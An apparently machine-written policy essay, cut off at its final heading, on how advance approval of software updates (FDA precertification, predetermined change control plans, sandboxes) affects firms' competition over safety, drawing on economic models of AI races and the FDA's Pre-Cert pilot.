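# Regulation That Lets Firms Update Products Quickly, and Its Effect on Competition over Safety

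## What it means to approve changes in advance

Premarket review is a regulator's examination of a product before a firm may sell it. New medicines, aircraft, reactors and many medical devices go through it. It suits products that stay the same for years after sale, but software makers rewrite their products every few weeks, and eventually the product in use is no longer the one the regulator examined. Some regulators have therefore begun to approve changes in advance, giving permission once for a whole class of updates that the firm can then release without a fresh review. Whether this rewards firms for taking safety seriously, or mostly lets them ship faster, is an open question. It also matters for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses licences for these models and warns against both stifling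 innovation and moving too slowly.

### One program, two updates

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a hospital program reads chest X-rays and moves any that may show a collapsed lung to the top of the radiologist's queue. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such software as a medical device, has cleared it for sale. A year later, the maker has two updates ready. One lets the program read images from a portable scanner. The other corrects its failure to detect collapsed lungs in patients who already have a chest tube, which nobody tested for before launch.

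The chest-tube fix and the scanner feature probably both have to wait for a new clearance. Federal rules require a new submission when a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or when it alters the intended use in a major way. FDA explains in *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) that the effect may be good or bad. A firm that changes its software to reduce a known risk, or because patients have been harmed, therefore likely needs a new clearance before it can sell the changed version.

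Firms can usually release an update without FDA review if it only strengthens cybersecurity or only returns the software to the specification the FDA last cleared. The chest-tube fix might qualify under the second exception if that specification already included a certain accuracy for such patients. If it didn't, the firm has to rewrite the specification, and the exception probably no longer applies. A firm can also add a redundant safeguard without review if the cleared version already controlled the hazard well. Where the cleared version did not, and serious harm could follow without the new safeguard, the firm likely needs clearance first, so the fixes patients need most are among the most likely to be delayed.

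There is some reason for this, since a fix, like any other change to the code, can break something else. The FDA gives the example of an operating-system upgrade that disrupts a device's drivers. Still, the maker of the X-ray program now has a correction it can't ship.

How long a firm waits depends on the review route. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes three. A 510(k) notification is for a low- to moderate-risk device that resembles one already on the market, and the firm must show that the two are substantially equivalent. A De Novo request is for a low- to moderate-risk device with no similar device on the market. Premarket approval (PMA) is for high-risk devices, whose makers must demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on a comparison to another device.

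The X-ray program could take the 510(k) route, the quickest on paper. The average submission now runs to more than 1,000 pages, over twice its length in 2009. The FDA aims to decide 95% of cases within 90 days of its own working time. The target for total time, including the firm's, was 112 days by fiscal 2025, according to *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V*, the consultancy Innolitics' comparison of the agreements under which device firms pay fees and the FDA accepts deadlines. The next agreement would set that target at 128 days in 2028 and lower it to 112 by 2032, the same as in 2025. Actual times look longer, averaging 140 to 175 days in a year when the agency lost staff, according to trade figures cited in *Study Shows Extended FDA Clearance Time for Medical Devices*, from In Compliance Magazine.

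At that pace, a firm that wanted to release one significant version a month would have about five under review at any moment. More likely, it would submit changes in batches, and a finished fix would have to wait for the rest of its batch before review could start.

Changes already make up much of the regulator's work. Emergo by UL, another consultancy, searched the FDA's databases and counted 2,210 supplements in 2025, which are mostly requests to change an approved device, and 41 new premarket approvals, a ratio of more than fifty to one. The rules for these approvals developed around what Solaiman (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, calls "locked" algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input. The FDA acknowledged in *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) that device law is poorly suited to fast cycles of change, including changes a firm may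 need to make quickly to keep a device safe.

### Four designs

A regulator can start to shorten the queue by judging the company instead of the product. The FDA explored this approach, called precertification, in a pilot with nine firms that ended in 2022 without changing how any product reached the market. Under the FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019), examiners would have appraised a firm on product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and "proactive culture", which roughly means the habit of watching how products perform in use and acting on the results. The program was to have two levels. According to MedTech Dive, Level 1 was for capable firms with no experience selling medical software, and Level 2 was for firms with a track record.

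According to Clinical Research News' *FDA Exploring New Approach To Software Oversight* (2019), any precertified firm could have made minor changes without review. A Level 2 firm could also have launched lower-risk products and made many major changes to them. In return, firms would have continually shared performance data with the agency. They would have kept this permission until something cast doubt on their appraisal. Recurring harm to patients, a reorganisation, a merger or a move into a new field of medicine could each have prompted another appraisal.

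A change plan is narrower because it permits only the changes it covers. When the firm applies to sell the product, it describes the changes it expects to make, how it will build and test each one, what result each must reach, and what risks the changes carry. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends these contents for software that uses AI. Once the agency has approved the plan, *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code lets the firm make any change consistent with it without filing again. The maker of the X-ray program could have listed retraining on images from new scanners, with a minimum accuracy on a set of test images. It could then have released the portable-scanner update as soon as the update met that minimum.

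The chest-tube fix is harder to approve in advance because nobody foresaw the fault. A firm with unusual foresight might have listed retraining for any group of patients the program serves poorly. Otherwise, the plan doesn't cover the fix, and the firm has to determine whether it needs a new submission, as it would without a plan. The penalty for departing from an approved plan is severe, at least on paper. In the 2024 edition of the same guidance, the FDA warned that doing so would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or a court order. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new submission.

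Another design leaves the decision with the firm. The regulator examines the original product and publishes a test for what counts as a significant change, which the firm then applies to each update. American 510(k) devices without a change plan already work this way, and the EU's transition rules for older medical devices require a similar judgement. The firm asks whether the update creates a serious new risk, alters a safeguard against serious harm, or could significantly affect clinical performance. If every answer is no, it keeps its reasoning on file and releases the update. FDA tells firms to compare each new version with the last one the agency cleared, rather than with the most recent release, so that small changes can't add up to a large one unnoticed. Once an update is significant, alone or combined with earlier changes, the firm must submit it for review.

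The firm has an obvious commercial conflict of interest when it decides whether its own change needs review. Inspectors may ask for the records, but only afterwards. The FDA admits that it and manufacturers have sometimes interpreted words such as "significant" differently, and it has been publishing guidance on the point since 1997.

Last, a regulator can allow a product into real use on a small scale. Financial regulators do this for new financial-technology firms through regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised live trials with limits on customers, time or scale, and sometimes with relaxed rules. Device law has something similar, the investigational device exemption, which a research guide from Case Western Reserve University describes as a way to use a device in a clinical study to collect evidence for a later application. The regulator reviews the trial plan and its safeguards. The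 firm may then operate within the limits until the trial ends or the regulator stops it, and after that the firm needs ordinary permission. This approach suits the portable-scanner feature but is poorly suited to the chest-tube fix, because every hospital outside the trial keeps the fault.

Of the four designs, precertification permits the most with the least evidence about any particular update, since nobody outside the firm needs to have reviewed it. A change plan gives the regulator much more information, but only about changes that someone anticipated. All four designs also move work from before the sale to after it, where the FDA has been weaker. A commenter on the precertification plan told MedTech Dive that the agency has historically had much more power over whether a product reaches the market than over what happens afterward.

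### Two predictions

Safety infrastructure is the staff, tests, monitoring, rollback tools and records a firm uses to find and fix dangerous faults. (A rollback tool returns users to an earlier version when a new one causes problems.) Safety competition is rivalry in which being safer gives a firm a commercial advantage. Advance approval could encourage this competition by rewarding firms that have good safety infrastructure. Getting to market months before a rival is worth money, and if only firms with that infrastructure can get the head start, firms have a reason to build it.

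The FDA hoped for something like this, though its own list of expected benefits fits that hope a little awkwardly. A table in the FDA's 2019 precertification model lists both improved safety and faster access to the market as benefits for developers, but only faster access as a benefit for investors. The table is only illustrative, but investors would presumably see their benefits the same way.

The hope that approving changes in advance will make firms compete over safety can be tested. Firms that stand to gain from the permission should spend more on testing and monitoring than similar firms that can't get it, and they should begin before they qualify. Dangerous failures per user should then fall. If the firms that qualify are the ones that were already careful, and nobody changes anything to get in, the regime has sorted firms without improving them or making them compete over safety.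 That may still be worth having, since it frees reviewers to look at the other firms.

A sceptic would predict that firms will release more updates but spend the same or less on the safety of each one, and that failures won't decline. In that case, advance approval only lets firms get updates to market faster.

A firm's total safety spending can rise while its spending per update falls. Suppose the X-ray firm used to release two updates a year and spent $1 million on the safety of each. Under advance approval it releases ten and spends $400,000 on each. Its total safety spending has doubled, from $2 million to $4 million, but its spending per update has dropped by 60%. Supporters of the regime will cite the total and critics the amount per update, but neither figure measures patient safety, which can only be judged from the failures that occur. Some of the drop may be harmless, because one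 monitoring system or rollback tool serves all ten updates. Ten small changes may also be easier to test than two big ones. Or the firm may just be testing less.

Counting failures alone would make the faster regime look worse than it is, though, because the harm from a dangerous fault grows in proportion to the time it stays in use, and a slow regime keeps it in use longer. Suppose the firm takes 30 days to notice the chest-tube problem, 20 to correct it and 10 to install the correction in hospitals. Patients are exposed to the fault for 60 days without a review, and for 180 days with a review of 120 days, a little over the FDA's target. If faults are equally serious and widespread under both regimes, they could be three times as common under the faster one before it did more harm than the slower one.

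That calculation assumes that the fix works and that the firm can't limit the damage sooner by warning hospitals or withdrawing the program, which it often can. Advance approval removes only the 120-day wait for review. To shorten the 30 days before it notices the fault, the firm has to pay for monitoring. Advance approval also helps only if it covers the fix. If regulators approved planned features in advance but still reviewed unplanned repairs the old way, patients would face more new faults and wait just as long for repairs.

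## Working out whether faster updates pay for safety

A firm pays for advance approval in staff, tests and monitoring, and what it gets back is time. It gains by qualifying if

updates per year × months saved per update × value of a month > yearly cost of qualifying,

where the value of a month is the extra profit from having one update on sale a month sooner.

In an invented example, the X-ray firm releases four significant updates a year, and skipping the review brings each forward by 2.5 months. That is somewhat less than a full review takes, because the firm needs part of that time for its own testing. Each month gained on an update is worth $0.6 million, so skipping review earns the firm 4 × 2.5 × $0.6 million, or $6 million a year. If the safety infrastructure that the regulator demands costs $5 million a year, the firm builds it and comes out $1 million ahead. A smaller rival releases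 just as many updates, but each month is worth only $0.1 million to it. Skipping review would earn it $1 million a year, less than the $5 million cost, so it stays with ordinary review.

Only the extra cost matters when a firm decides whether to apply. A firm that already spends $4.5 million a year on the required staff and tests, for its own reasons, needs to spend another $0.5 million to qualify. Even the small rival would apply if it already spent that much, though it would change very little to qualify.

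The months saved by qualifying depend on how slow ordinary review is, so faster ordinary review weakens the reward for safety. If the FDA shortened its queue so that qualifying saved one month per update, the X-ray firm would gain only $2.4 million and would stop paying the $5 million. A regulator that wants to keep the reward large therefore has a reason to keep ordinary review slow, even though this delays other firms' updates, including repairs.

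Getting through review a month sooner is also not always worth much to a firm. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models firms that decide when to release an AI product with safety risks. Firms may release too early when being first brings an advantage, and this is more likely the more similar their technologies are. But a firm may also wait to learn from a rival's experience, in which case it has no use for a faster review.

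### Failures per update and failures per year

Suppose the X-ray firm qualifies and its new tests work. Before, it released four updates a year and 2% of its updates introduced a dangerous failure, so the expected number of failures was 0.08 a year, or about one every twelve years. Now only 0.5% of updates introduce one, but the firm releases 24 a year. Although each update is four times safer, the expected number of failures has risen to 0.12 a year, or about one every eight years. At 16 updates a year, it would be the same as before, since 16 × 0.5% = 0.08.

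A qualification test that looked only at failures per update would pass this firm easily. The investment formula makes the problem worse, because it rewards frequency directly. The small rival could cover its $5 million by releasing 20 updates a year, if it had enough new features to make each of them worth as much as before. (Cutting the same four updates into twenty pieces wouldn't help it, since each piece would be worth less.)

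How long each fault stays in use can reverse the result again. If exposure lasts as long as it did for the chest-tube fault, 60 days without a review and 180 with one, the faster regime gives 0.12 × 60, or 7.2 expected days of exposure a year, and the slower one gives 0.08 × 180, or 14.4. If the faster regime speeds up new features but leaves repairs in the ordinary queue, it gives 0.12 × 180, or 21.6 days, the worst of the three. These calculations treat every failure as equally harmful, which favors the slower regime if its less frequent updates are also larger.

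### Pass marks and graded privileges

A firm that gains by qualifying still has no reason to exceed the requirements. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a regulator that admits every AI model above a fixed safety threshold. Extra safety costs money and earns nothing, so each firm spends exactly what the threshold requires, or stays out if market access is worth less than that cost.

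Graded privileges give firms a reason to improve safety beyond the level that first qualifies them for faster updates. If a higher grade saved the X-ray firm another month on each of its four updates a year, at $0.6 million a month, it would be worth $2.4 million a year, and the firm would spend up to that much more on safety each year to get it. Once a firm reaches the top grade, the privileges give it no reason to improve further.

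Bornstein and colleagues avoid this problem by making the reward relative. The regulator randomly pairs the models that pass and gives a premium to the safer one in each pair. The premium could be, for example, a tax credit or fast-tracked deployment, which is close to what advance approval offers. Every participating firm then spends more than the threshold requires. The extra spending is v × F(v) minus the area under F between zero and v, where v is what the premium is worth to the firm and F(v) is the chance that a random rival values it less. Most of the increase comes from the firms that value the premium most. If valuations were spread evenly from zero to $6 million, a firm at the top of that range would spend an extra $3 million on safety, and a firm in the middle would spend an extra $0.75 million.

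Bornstein and colleagues report about 20% more safety compliance and 15% more participation than under a plain threshold. They calculated those gains using assumed valuations, and no real firm took part. The theory also assumes that the regulator can measure safety accurately and that firms can raise their safety scores only by spending more. A firm that can train its product to the test could win the premium without making the product safer. If the premium is faster updates rather than a tax credit, the winner may also release more often and so have more failures per year.

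How the people who check safety are paid also matters. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, model a market in which AI companies hire private regulators to show that they meet government targets. If the government rewards these regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, companies learn to adjust their conduct to how closely the regulators are looking, and the regulators lose their reason to develop better tests. Bova and colleagues recommend paying the regulators unless they miss something they should have caught.

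### When rivals qualify too

Part of the gain from releasing an update a month sooner comes from sales taken from a rival. Suppose that $0.4 million of the $0.6 million the X-ray firm gains from each month saved is business taken from one competitor of equal size, and that each firm can save ten months a year across its four updates. A firm that qualifies alone gains $6 million and pays $5 million, while its competitor loses $4 million. If both qualify, neither takes customers from the other, so each gains only the remaining $2 million, pays $5 million and ends up $3 million worse off than if neither had applied. Yet neither wants to drop out alone, because it would then lose $4 million instead of $3 million.

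Patients may benefit, because both firms now run safety infrastructure that neither had before. But neither firm has an advantage over the other any longer, and both release updates faster. Both would also save money if the regulator made qualifying cheaper, so they will probably ask for that.

Less accurate certification can also weaken price competition. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025) considers two sellers of equal quality. If both obtain an accurate certificate, buyers value their products equally, and price competition drives profits to zero. With a less accurate certificate, one seller may appear better than the other, and expected profits are positive. Sellers can therefore prefer less accurate certification even when all of their products are good.

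High fixed costs preserve the advantage by keeping small firms out. The small rival in the example could be as careful as the X-ray firm and still lose $4 million a year by qualifying. That is a defect in an ordinary product market, but it is less clearly one when the risks are catastrophic. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI). It finds that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value, and that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments. A barrier to entry might then reduce risk, though it would do so whether or not the firms in the market were careful.

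### Whether buyers will pay for safety

A certificate can be worth more to a firm than the time it saves if buyers who can't judge safety themselves treat it as evidence of safety. It is only good evidence if careless firms find it harder to get. Suppose that each year the certificate brings in $6 million and costs a careful firm $3 million to earn, while a careless firm would have to spend $8 million. Only the careful firm applies, so buyers can tell the two apart. If the careless firm finds a way to qualify for $4 million, both apply, and buyers can no longer use the certificate to distinguish them.

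AI may already be making it easier for a careless firm to pass as a careful one. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models people who use AI to signal their ability. In the model, AI makes imitation easier and narrows the visible differences between people, so a second kind of evidence, which AI can't easily replace, matters more. Written procedures and test plans look easy to imitate with AI, but several years of failure records from real use should be much harder to fake, provided that someone other than the firm can check them.

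Buyers are most willing to pay for safety when accidents cost them money. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider of a large language model and several competing firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies with customer chatbots. The agencies bear the cost when the chatbot gives bad advice, so they pay more for access to a safer model, and the provider earns something from safety even though it isn't liable. But it earns less than the full benefit of that safety, so it may invest too little. In this analysis, a minimum safety standard raises investment, but a strict one cuts profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

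A minimum standard can also backfire, at least in the model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). If the regulator sets a low standard only for the firms that adapt a general AI model, the developer of that model can cut its own safety work and let those firms make up the difference. In one numerical example, such a standard lowered safety in two of three fields. Setting standards for both the developer and the adapting firms avoided this. Tsoy finds no backfiring and attributes the different result to the earlier paper's use of simple quadratic costs and to its not directly modelling competition between the adapting firms.

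The disagreement matters to any regulator that might qualify the maker of a hospital program but not the developer of the AI model underneath. Neither result is easy to apply to the largest risks, because Tsoy leaves out catastrophes and buyers can't be expected to pay to avoid harm that falls mostly on other people.

### Approval, withdrawal and liability

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, study how much scrutiny a product should get before its sale and how much after. In their model a product is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. Before release, the firm has to pay for tests to get evidence. After release, evidence arrives without that cost, but a bad product does harm in the meantime. The ideal policy sets three levels of confidence that the product is good. The firm should give up testing if confidence falls to the lowest level, release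 the product if confidence reaches the highest, and withdraw it later if confidence falls to a level in between. An unregulated firm would release at once and never withdraw, because it earns the same from a good product as from a bad one.

The best policy depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm. If none does, the regulator can achieve the ideal policy through liability alone, by making the firm pay for all the harm. If a great deal does, as with a vaccine, the firm already has too little reason to test, and liability would discourage it further. The regulator should then drop liability and rely on approval and withdrawal, with both standards more lenient than the ideal. The two standards always move in the same direction in the model, so it doesn't support easing approval and tightening withdrawal to get firms to test more.

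The regulator's power to withdraw products is enough to encourage testing. A firm that knows the regulator will withdraw its product at a set level of confidence always does some testing before launch, however expensive testing is. It also tests more than it would under a liability rule that led it to withdraw the product at the same point, because liability lowers what it expects to earn from a launch.

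These results assume a single firm, so they do not cover competition over safety. They also assume that all evidence is public, which is doubtful for software, where the firm collects most of the data. If customers abandoned bad products quickly, the firm would have its own reasons to be careful, and there would be less need for regulation.

Firms may also avoid investigating whether their products cause harm. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) model a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its harms, and a regulator that can act only once the product is on the market. They work out the fines, bans and investigation budgets that would make the regulator's decisions efficient, and find that under those rules the firm does no investigating. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, discovering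 the harm only brings the firm a fine. If the regulator bans them, the firm could save its product by revealing the harm, but the maximum fine then takes all the profit. To get firms to investigate, the regulator has to accept some inefficiency, for example by limiting fines when the expected harm is large.

In Figueroa and colleagues' model, competition makes each firm investigate less, though several firms together may find more than a monopolist would. The main problem with applying the model to update regimes is that Figueroa and colleagues have in mind products that are hard to modify, such as asbestos or lead paint. A software firm can often repair a fault it finds, which gives it a reason to look, especially if it can release the repair without a review.

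Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study when a regulator should commit not to re-examine something it has approved. In their model, the approved activity produces new information but is costly to undo. Rollback tools make updates less costly to undo, which presumably strengthens the case for keeping the right to re-examine them.

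### Racing

In the investment formula, safety buys speed. Most models of AI races start from the opposite assumption, that safety costs speed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give each team a score equal to its capability minus its safety level, which runs from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score wins, and its chance of causing a disaster is one minus its safety level. A team that trims its precautions improves its chance of winning but adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance at

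safety = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

Here n is the number of teams, and capability varies between 0 and μ. How much a team minds losing is e, which ranges from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ and e are both 1, teams choose a safety level of 0.5 if there are two of them and 0.2 if there are five, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If e falls to 0.5 and there are two teams, both take full precautions.

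The result arises because safety work lowers a firm's score, and advance approval is meant to make it raise the score instead. This works if qualifying saves a firm more time than the safety work takes. Firms still face the same pressure to skip precautions that the qualification test doesn't cover, because those precautions still slow them down.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask in *To regulate or not* when regulating such a race helps. Developers who skip precautions move s times as fast as the others but risk a setback that wipes out their winnings. In a short race for a large prize, everyone does better with precautions if the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/s. But developers who copy the most successful strategy settle on precautions only if that chance is above 1 − 1/(3s). At s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%, and regulation helps between them. Above 78%, developers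 take precautions without regulation, and below 33%, regulation gives up benefits that were worth the risk. In a long race, encouraging risk helps under some conditions.

Narrowing the careless developer's lead does little in this model, because even a tiny lead wins the whole prize. At s = 1.1 the boundaries are 9% and 70%, so the range in which regulation is needed gets wider. An update rule would have to put careful firms ahead, since closing most of the gap wouldn't be enough.

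People don't seem to weigh the risk as closely as the theory assumes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a similar race in pairs. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps instead of one but raised the chance of a setback, up to a maximum set at 10%, 60% or 90%. Players took no fewer risks when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. In the fullest analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 80% higher after the rival had made one, and players who fell behind tended to take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after the data failed to support their planned hypotheses, so the findings need to be replicated. If firms behave the same way, a privilege that puts some of them months ahead could push the rest to take more risks with safety.

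Racing isn't inevitable even without a regulator. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continually choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If that risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses to let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can be an equilibrium. Restraint is harder when firms can't see each other's progress, because one can build a lead before its rival can respond.

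Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% once teams know their own capabilities, and stays at 67% if they also know each other's. Their teams choose only once, so information mainly helps them see when cutting precautions is to their advantage, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival speed up and respond. *Information Hazards in AI Races* adds another exception, in which a team discovers it is far behind and gives up, which lowers the risk. Firms that release updates repeatedly are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's setting, which favours requiring them to disclose what they have built but not yet released.

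In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates the outcomes of a race between three frontier AI developers. If they race, they go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. Requiring every developer to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, with no limit on speed, would cut it only to 54%. A developer that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

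Audits don't slow the race in this model, since each developer still gains as much from speeding up. Advance approval would add to that gain by making speed the reward for passing. The size of these effects depends a lot on Gan's inputs. The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would put half their computing power into research. If the race lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest leads them to choose that share.

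## Judging the firm before its products: the FDA's precertification pilot

Precertification only works if a regulator can tell a careful firm from a careless one. From 2017 to 2022, the FDA ran a pilot to try to work out how to do this for makers of medical software. Nine companies took part, including Apple, Fitbit and Johnson & Johnson, according to Healthcare Dive. The pilot covered software that works as a medical device on its own, like the X-ray program, but not software built into a machine.

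### The procedure

Under the 2019 plan, the FDA would appraise the firm, decide how much review each of its products needed, carry out a shortened review where necessary, and then monitor the product in use.

The FDA recognised that culture can vary a lot between the units of a large company, so it let each company choose which unit to put forward. A company with one careful division and one careless one would presumably choose the careful one. A team would then spend two to five days with that unit, interviewing the people who did the work and following a few products through development. The FDA didn't want the visit to be an audit, and said that its main purpose was not to collect evidence of compliance. In the pilot, each team included experts in software, clinical practice, premarket review, compliance and business operations.

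The team looked at twelve elements. Four concern the organisation's leadership, openness with outsiders, people, and infrastructure. Another four are processes that run throughout a product's life, covering risk management, control of versions and changes, measurement and improvement, and supervision of outside suppliers. The last four are stages in the software's life: working out what users need, design and development, testing, and deployment and maintenance.

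For each element, the firm would explain what it did and choose its own indicators to show that this worked. In one of the FDA's illustrations, a firm shows that it learns from real-world data by tracking how quickly it gets changes to market and whether users' comments after a new feature are positive or negative. The firm also tracks critical defects and complaints, but speed is one of its two headline measures of excellence. If a regime rewards careful firms with faster release, it would be circular to treat fast release as evidence of care.

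The next step was to decide how much review a product needed. The FDA borrowed a scheme from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, which sorts software into four types. The type depends on how serious the patient's condition is, and on whether the software diagnoses or treats it, guides the next steps in care, or only supplies information. Type IV, the highest, covers software that diagnoses or treats critical conditions. The X-ray program would probably be Type III, because sorting a queue counts as guiding care and a collapsed lung can be life-threatening. The firm would work out the type and FDA staff would confirm it.

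For a program like this one, only a major change by a Level 1 firm would have needed a review, and that review would have been shortened. If the maker had reached Level 2, it could have sent the chest-tube fix straight to hospitals. At Level 1, it would have had to know whether the fix was major or minor, and the FDA hadn't settled how to tell them apart. The agency planned to start with its existing guidance on software changes, under which fixes that reduce a serious risk often need a new clearance.

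The shortened review left out documents that mainly show that a firm develops software in an orderly way, because the appraisal had already covered that. It kept whatever was specific to the product, including the clinical algorithm, the evidence of clinical performance, the analysis of hazards and security threats, and the instructions for use. Reviewers might have used screen sharing or examined the firm's test logs directly. A firm whose products repeatedly failed this review would have had its precertification re-examined.

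Before launch, the firm and the FDA would also agree on what data the firm would collect afterwards, how often, and with what targets. The data would cover patients' health, users' experience, and the reliability and security of the software. In one of the FDA's examples, a program that looks for disease on scans records both its finding and the radiologist's final reading. The firm notices that false alarms are rising, traces them to a defect and corrects it. The corrected trend then counts in favour of the firm keeping its precertification.

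The FDA planned to look at trends and summaries rather than raw data, so it would probably have missed the chest-tube fault. The fault was there from the first day, so it produced no trend, and it wouldn't have stood out in a summary. Suppose the program finds 95% of collapsed lungs in patients without a chest tube but only 60% in patients with one, who account for one case in twenty. Its overall rate is still 93%. To find the fault, someone has to break the results down by type of patient and think to separate out those with chest tubes.

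### More than 250 indicators

By the end of the pilot, the FDA had gathered more than 250 indicators and metrics from the firms, the published literature and public comments. Many of them overlapped, because firms measured the same thing under different names and calculated it in different ways. The FDA sorted them into nine categories: complaints, data quality, defects, device activation and use, regression testing, releases, rollbacks, services and security. (Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change, to see whether the change has broken anything.)

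Firms recorded how often they had returned users to an earlier version, how many installed copies these rollbacks affected, and how long the product was unavailable. They also counted failed deployments over 30 days and the critical incidents that a deployment caused. Measures of defects included the number per thousand lines of code and the share of corrected defects that stayed corrected. A firm that resolved 200 defects and had to reopen 10 would score 95% on the latter.

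Indicators like these are useful to a firm's own managers, but they are a poor fit for deciding which firms to precertify, because a firm can score well without having safe products. One indicator divides critical defects by all defects reported. A firm with 5 critical defects among 50 scores 10%, and if its staff log another 50 trivial ones, the score improves to 5% although the product is no safer. A firm may have no rollbacks because its software is flawless or because it has no working rollback tool. Complaints per unit sold will fall if the firm makes its complaint form harder to find.

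The FDA still found indicators of how processes worked over time more informative than written procedures alone. It also noticed that the firms differed in maturity. Some could show that they followed their own procedures. More mature firms could show that they used their indicators to keep products safe, and the most mature could point to specific times they had changed a process or device because of an indicator. This last kind of evidence is probably the hardest to invent, because there should be a record of the change that an examiner can ask to see.

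The pilot never had a pass mark. The FDA began without fixed criteria to avoid constraining the design too early, and it concluded in 2022 that the resulting appraisals were less specific than regulatory decisions would require. In its 2020 update, *Developing the Software Precertification Program*, the FDA was still planning to model possible thresholds for excellence. None of the nine firms could have failed, so nobody learned whether the appraisal could distinguish good firms from bad ones.

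### Two tests of the shorter review

The FDA did test the narrower question of whether reviewers could reach a sound decision about a product from an appraisal of the firm and a shorter file. In the first test, staff took complete files for software the agency had already reviewed, extracted the parts that the shortened review would keep, and gave these to experienced reviewers with a mock appraisal summary. The team had based the summary on site visits to pilot firms and on public comments.

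In its 2019 mid-year update, the FDA judged that the test had met its objectives, and reviewers generally reported that they could have reached a decision with this material. The FDA was more guarded in its 2022 report. Medium-length summaries had raised more questions than they answered, particularly among reviewers who had never seen an appraisal. Reviewers could use either a bare statement that the firm was precertified, which they would take on trust, or a detailed report, which they would study in depth alongside the product.

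Lenz (2022), in *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, pointed out that writing the detailed report for a particular device could be as burdensome as writing the documents it replaces. The bare statement saves work, but the reviewer must then trust an appraisal that had no pass mark.

Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green who represents device firms, had a more basic complaint about this test. In remarks excerpted by his firm, he said that the FDA had repackaged the information it always received, which suggested to him that precertification was nothing fundamentally new. That seems a little harsh, because moving the process documents into a single appraisal would spare a firm from resubmitting them with every product. But the test was easy on the new system. A harder version would have included files for products that later harmed patients, to see whether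 reviewers with the shorter file let more of them through. The FDA doesn't describe trying this.

The second test used new applications. Under the 2019 test plan, the FDA would appraise a firm, which would then submit an ordinary application with everything the law required. Staff would assemble a mock package from the appraisal and parts of the application, and hide the rest. A separate team would try to reach a decision from the mock package, and could ask to see particular hidden parts if it got stuck. The official decision would rest on the full application.

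The 2020 update reported that reviewers on the separate team varied in which hidden information they needed before they could match the outcome of an ordinary review. They found it essential to have the documents linking the clinical evidence to what the product is meant to do and how well it does it. Information from the appraisals gave useful context. The FDA intended to find out why the reviewers varied, but by 2022 it had decided that testing through De Novo applications was not the best method.

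The test plan also set an odd standard of success, because the FDA would consider its model confirmed once the framework stayed the same over several applications. A framework can stop changing because it works or because reviewers have got used to it, so stability alone wouldn't show that patients were as safe as before. To test that, the FDA would have had to allow some products onto the market after only the shorter review and count their failures. It had no authority to do this, and perhaps shouldn't have done it anyway.

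The most important finding in the FDA's 2022 report is that judging the organisation would not be enough to replace device-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. The FDA considered these reviews especially valuable for novel and higher-risk products. Even for low-risk devices, it needed to do more work to identify those for which an appraisal alone would be enough.

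The words "for all moderate-risk devices" mean that an appraisal might still be enough for a few of them. Lenz took the finding to mean that devices in the FDA's middle risk class still need premarket review, even when the firm's appraisal goes beyond ordinary manufacturing standards. The chest-tube fault suggests why. A well-run firm can overlook a group of patients, and an examiner who spends four days studying how it manages versions and trains its staff will overlook them too, so someone has to check how the program performs on those patients.

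The FDA kept part of the idea. It thought a robust appraisal could reduce the number of individual reviews and let the remaining ones concentrate on clinical data, cybersecurity and whatever else an appraisal can't reveal. Shorter reviews would help, but much less than the 2019 plan's offer to let Level 2 firms release major changes directly.

### Nine firms and few devices

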